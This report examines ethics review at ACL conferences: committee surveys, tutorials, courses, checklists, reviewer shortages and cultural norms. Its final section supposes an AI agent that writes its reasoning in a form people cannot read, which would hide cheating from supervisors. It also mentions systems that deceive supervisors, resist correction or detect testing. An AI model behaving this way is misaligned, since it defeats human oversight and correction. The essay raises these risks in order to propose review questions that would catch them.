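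A fairer comparison is with NLP papers that were likely to need approval. At the ACL's 2020 annual meeting, 5.4% of accepted papers were in the track for new datasets and evaluation, while 1.7% of all papers mentioned a review board. Researchers who sought approval mostly did so for collecting or labelling data. Outside workshops, Santy and colleagues found only one paper whose authors had sought approval for reusing existing data in a new way, and one for a whole system.

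Papers often left out pay as well. According to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), a review by Shmueli and colleagues found that 10% of papers at three major NLP conferences used crowdsourcing, and only 17% of those mentioned payment. Both studies cover the years before the ARR checklist. Its questions about pay and ethics boards address the gaps they found, but only repeating both studies would show whether authors' behaviour has changed.

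### The Ethics Committee and its survey

In October 2021 the ACL set up a permanent Ethics Committee, with three co-chairs and six other members from the Americas, Europe and Asia. Until then, each conference had largely worked out its own rules. The committee writes guidelines and advises organisers, but decided not to review papers itself, as ACL reported in early 2022. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) is a separate body and need not follow the committee's advice.

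One of the committee's first projects was a survey of ACL members in January and February 2022. It asked whether a conference should be able to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, whether some applications should not be a topic of research, and who is accountable when someone misuses a language technology. It also asked what the committee's most urgent tasks were. Benotti, Fort and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing*, reported the answers to that last question:

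- 50% wanted more resources and discussion, to raise awareness and clarify the review policies.
- 36% specifically mentioned training materials for authors and reviewers.
- 26% wanted more outreach.

The committee took this as a mandate for teaching. The responses are reasonable evidence that respondents wanted help, but members who care about ethics were probably more likely to respond. The committee had hoped to publish its analysis by the end of February 2022, but presented the results at the annual meeting in July 2023.

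### Teaching

The committee's tutorials give participants invented summaries of research and ask them to find the ethical problems. One summary, adapted from a real study, describes a program that guesses from photographs whether people are gay. Participants consider whether anyone should research this question, who owns the photographs, whether they represent the population, and what harm a wrong guess would do.

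About 20 people took part in the ethics tutorial at EACL in 2023. *ACL 2025 Ethics Tutorial* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025) describes the tutorial at the ACL's 2025 meeting in Vienna, which had around 60 participants and added practice in flagging papers and writing ethics sections. A tutorial of this size cannot train all the authors at a conference with over 8,300 submissions, but the committee has published the materials for others to use.

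University courses reach more people, and can reach them before they have chosen a project. *Teaching Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (Fort, 2022) cites a 2015 survey with about 200 responses, in which 67.5% said the programmes they taught or studied in had no ethics class and 19% said there was one. Emily Bender began putting together a class at the University of Washington in late 2016, Yulia Tsvetkov has taught a course on ethics in NLP since 2017, and Karën Fort has taught the subject at several French universities since 2018. There are also courses in Argentina and the Netherlands. Bender, Hovy and Schofield (2020) gave an ACL tutorial for people who wanted to teach such courses.

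A student who has discussed annotators' wages in class may well budget for them later. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the later papers of students who did and did not take such a course.

### Whether review comes too late

The program chairs of NAACL 2021 doubted that a conference was the right place for ethics review. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues wrote that some authors would have had to rethink their research, which was impossible just before publication. A university board examines the plan in advance and may take months, while a conference committee has a few weeks. The committee sometimes objected to research that a board had approved, and the authors had little chance to explain themselves. The program chairs preferred to leave research on people to university boards, and suggested that the ACL run a permanent board for authors without access to one.

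The ethics chairs replied that a board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, and ethics review decides whether a conference should publish it. The program chairs thought the two questions were essentially the same.

An ethics board mainly protects research participants, and people such as a shop's customers may not count as participants. The board may also have no reason to ask what a company will do with the finished classifier. Rogers and colleagues add that laws and institutional practices differ greatly between countries, and that some boards lack the expertise to check whether research is legal. They say a professional society should set consistent minimum expectations. A permanent ACL board would help with some of these problems, but it would still need to persuade authors to apply before they start their research.

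The complaint about timing is correct, however. The email team can delete an address in a minute, but its annotators have already done about 56 hours of work for $100. Raising their pay to $15 an hour would cost about $730 more, and a conference could reasonably require that. The sample letter that Hakkani-Tur and colleagues published asked only for "a more robust discussion" of the technology's effects. Late review probably helps most in the next project, when the team knows that someone will ask about wages.

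### Box-ticking

ACL bodies disagree about checklists. ARR requires one, while the Ethics Committee declined to write its guidelines as a checklist because authors might tick every box and conclude that their research must be ethical. Benotti and Blackburn similarly worried that supervisors would teach new students to write ethics sections by formula. They had also heard from colleagues who thought the sections wasted research time, and one student reported that a supervisor had laughed when asked about them.

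ARR describes its checklist as a "point of reflection" and encourages authors to read it early. This works better for factual questions than for general ones. Once a team asked about pay has written "one cent a label", any reader can work out what the annotators earned, but a question about risks in general is easy to answer with a sentence that would fit any paper. A checklist therefore makes sense for wages, consent, licences and personal information, with the rest left to reviewers' judgment.

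### Uneven and overworked reviewers

A paper's treatment also depends on who handles it. Of the papers flagged at ACL 2024, 14% got an ethics review, compared with 59% at ACL 2025. Reviewers may have learned to flag papers more carefully, or the 2025 chairs may have been stricter. NAACL 2021 gave each paper two ethics reviewers and asked them to discuss any disagreement, but the ACL later advised that one review is enough. Having two reviewers assess some papers independently would at least show how often they disagree.

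ACL says on its ethics website that it is "sorely lacking" in volunteers for ethics reviews. It recommends ethics reviews for 5% of submissions and assumes that each volunteer reviews 2.5 papers. The 2026 meeting, with 12,148 submissions, would therefore need 243 volunteers to review 607 papers, even with only one review per paper. The formula that ACL gives organisers for recruiting reviewers would yield only 97 to 146, enough for 2% to 3% of submissions. According to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, the chairs of the 2025 meeting aimed for at least 150 reviewers and wanted two reviews per paper where possible.

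The NAACL ethics chairs hoped that ordinary reviewers would eventually take over ethics review, judging a paper's social impact as they judge its experiments. This would solve the shortage of specialists and is probably the right goal. But these reviewers submit ethics flags without explanations, so they would need training first.

### Whose norms

Some authors may object that ethics reviewers impose foreign values on them. The ACL tries to prevent this with its rule against applying national laws and by recruiting reviewers from many countries. The 40 members of the NAACL 2021 committee, including its chairs, worked in 22 countries, but 25 of them worked in Europe, the United States or Canada, and only six in Asia. At ACL 2021, 40% of the accepted long papers had a first author in China.

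In Benotti and Blackburn's data, 6% of accepted long papers from China had both an ethics section and an ethics review, compared with 14% of those from the United States. Among only the papers with an ethics section, 71% of those with a first author in China had gone through ethics review, compared with 57% for the United States and 41% for Europe. Few Chinese teams wrote an ethics section voluntarily, which raises China's percentage, so the 71% does not by itself show that reviewers singled out Chinese authors.

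The objection is a good reason not to apply British wages to annotators in Kenya, but it doesn't justify deferring to local norms in everything. Some countries punish people for being gay, and letting the authors' government decide in such cases would give the least protection to the people in most danger. For a program that could expose gay people there, ARR suggests that the reviewer point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

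### Whether the process reaches alignment risks

Ethics reviewers may raise the risk of AI systems escaping human control, but little in the process prompts anyone to do so. The examples in ARR's question about risks include disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training, unfairness, threats to privacy and attacks on models, but not systems that deceive their supervisors or resist correction. The nine invented summaries for the 2025 tutorial cover topics such as facial recognition, health care and stereotypes, and none has loss of control as its listed concern. Yet when Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 200 people to compare their concerns with those in the ethics statements, members of the public raised both loss of control and existential risk.

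Suppose a team trains an AI agent to do long programming jobs and finds that it works faster if it writes its reasoning in a form people cannot read. Supervisors would lose one way to notice when the agent is cheating. The team's paper involves no annotators or personal data, and its answer to the question about risks discusses only electricity use. An ordinary reviewer would have no obvious reason to flag it. If someone did, the ethics reviewer could cite the clause on evaluating systems and their risks in the code of ethics, but would also have to argue that the danger was outside the field's current norms. That might not be true if several other teams had already done the same thing.

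There are reasons not to extend ethics review to catastrophic risks from AI. Many ethics reviewers know more about consent and bias than about supervising AI agents. A general question about catastrophe would produce thousands of disclaimers, and honest authors would often not know what to write. The danger may also come from the combined effect of many papers that are harmless individually, or from company models that never go through conference review.

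A narrower question would avoid most of these problems. ARR could ask whether the work makes a system harder to monitor or better at recognising when people are testing it. Most authors could truthfully answer "no" in a few seconds. The team whose system's reasoning was unreadable would have to answer "yes" and explain what it had done about the problem, so other researchers would know about it before they copied the method.
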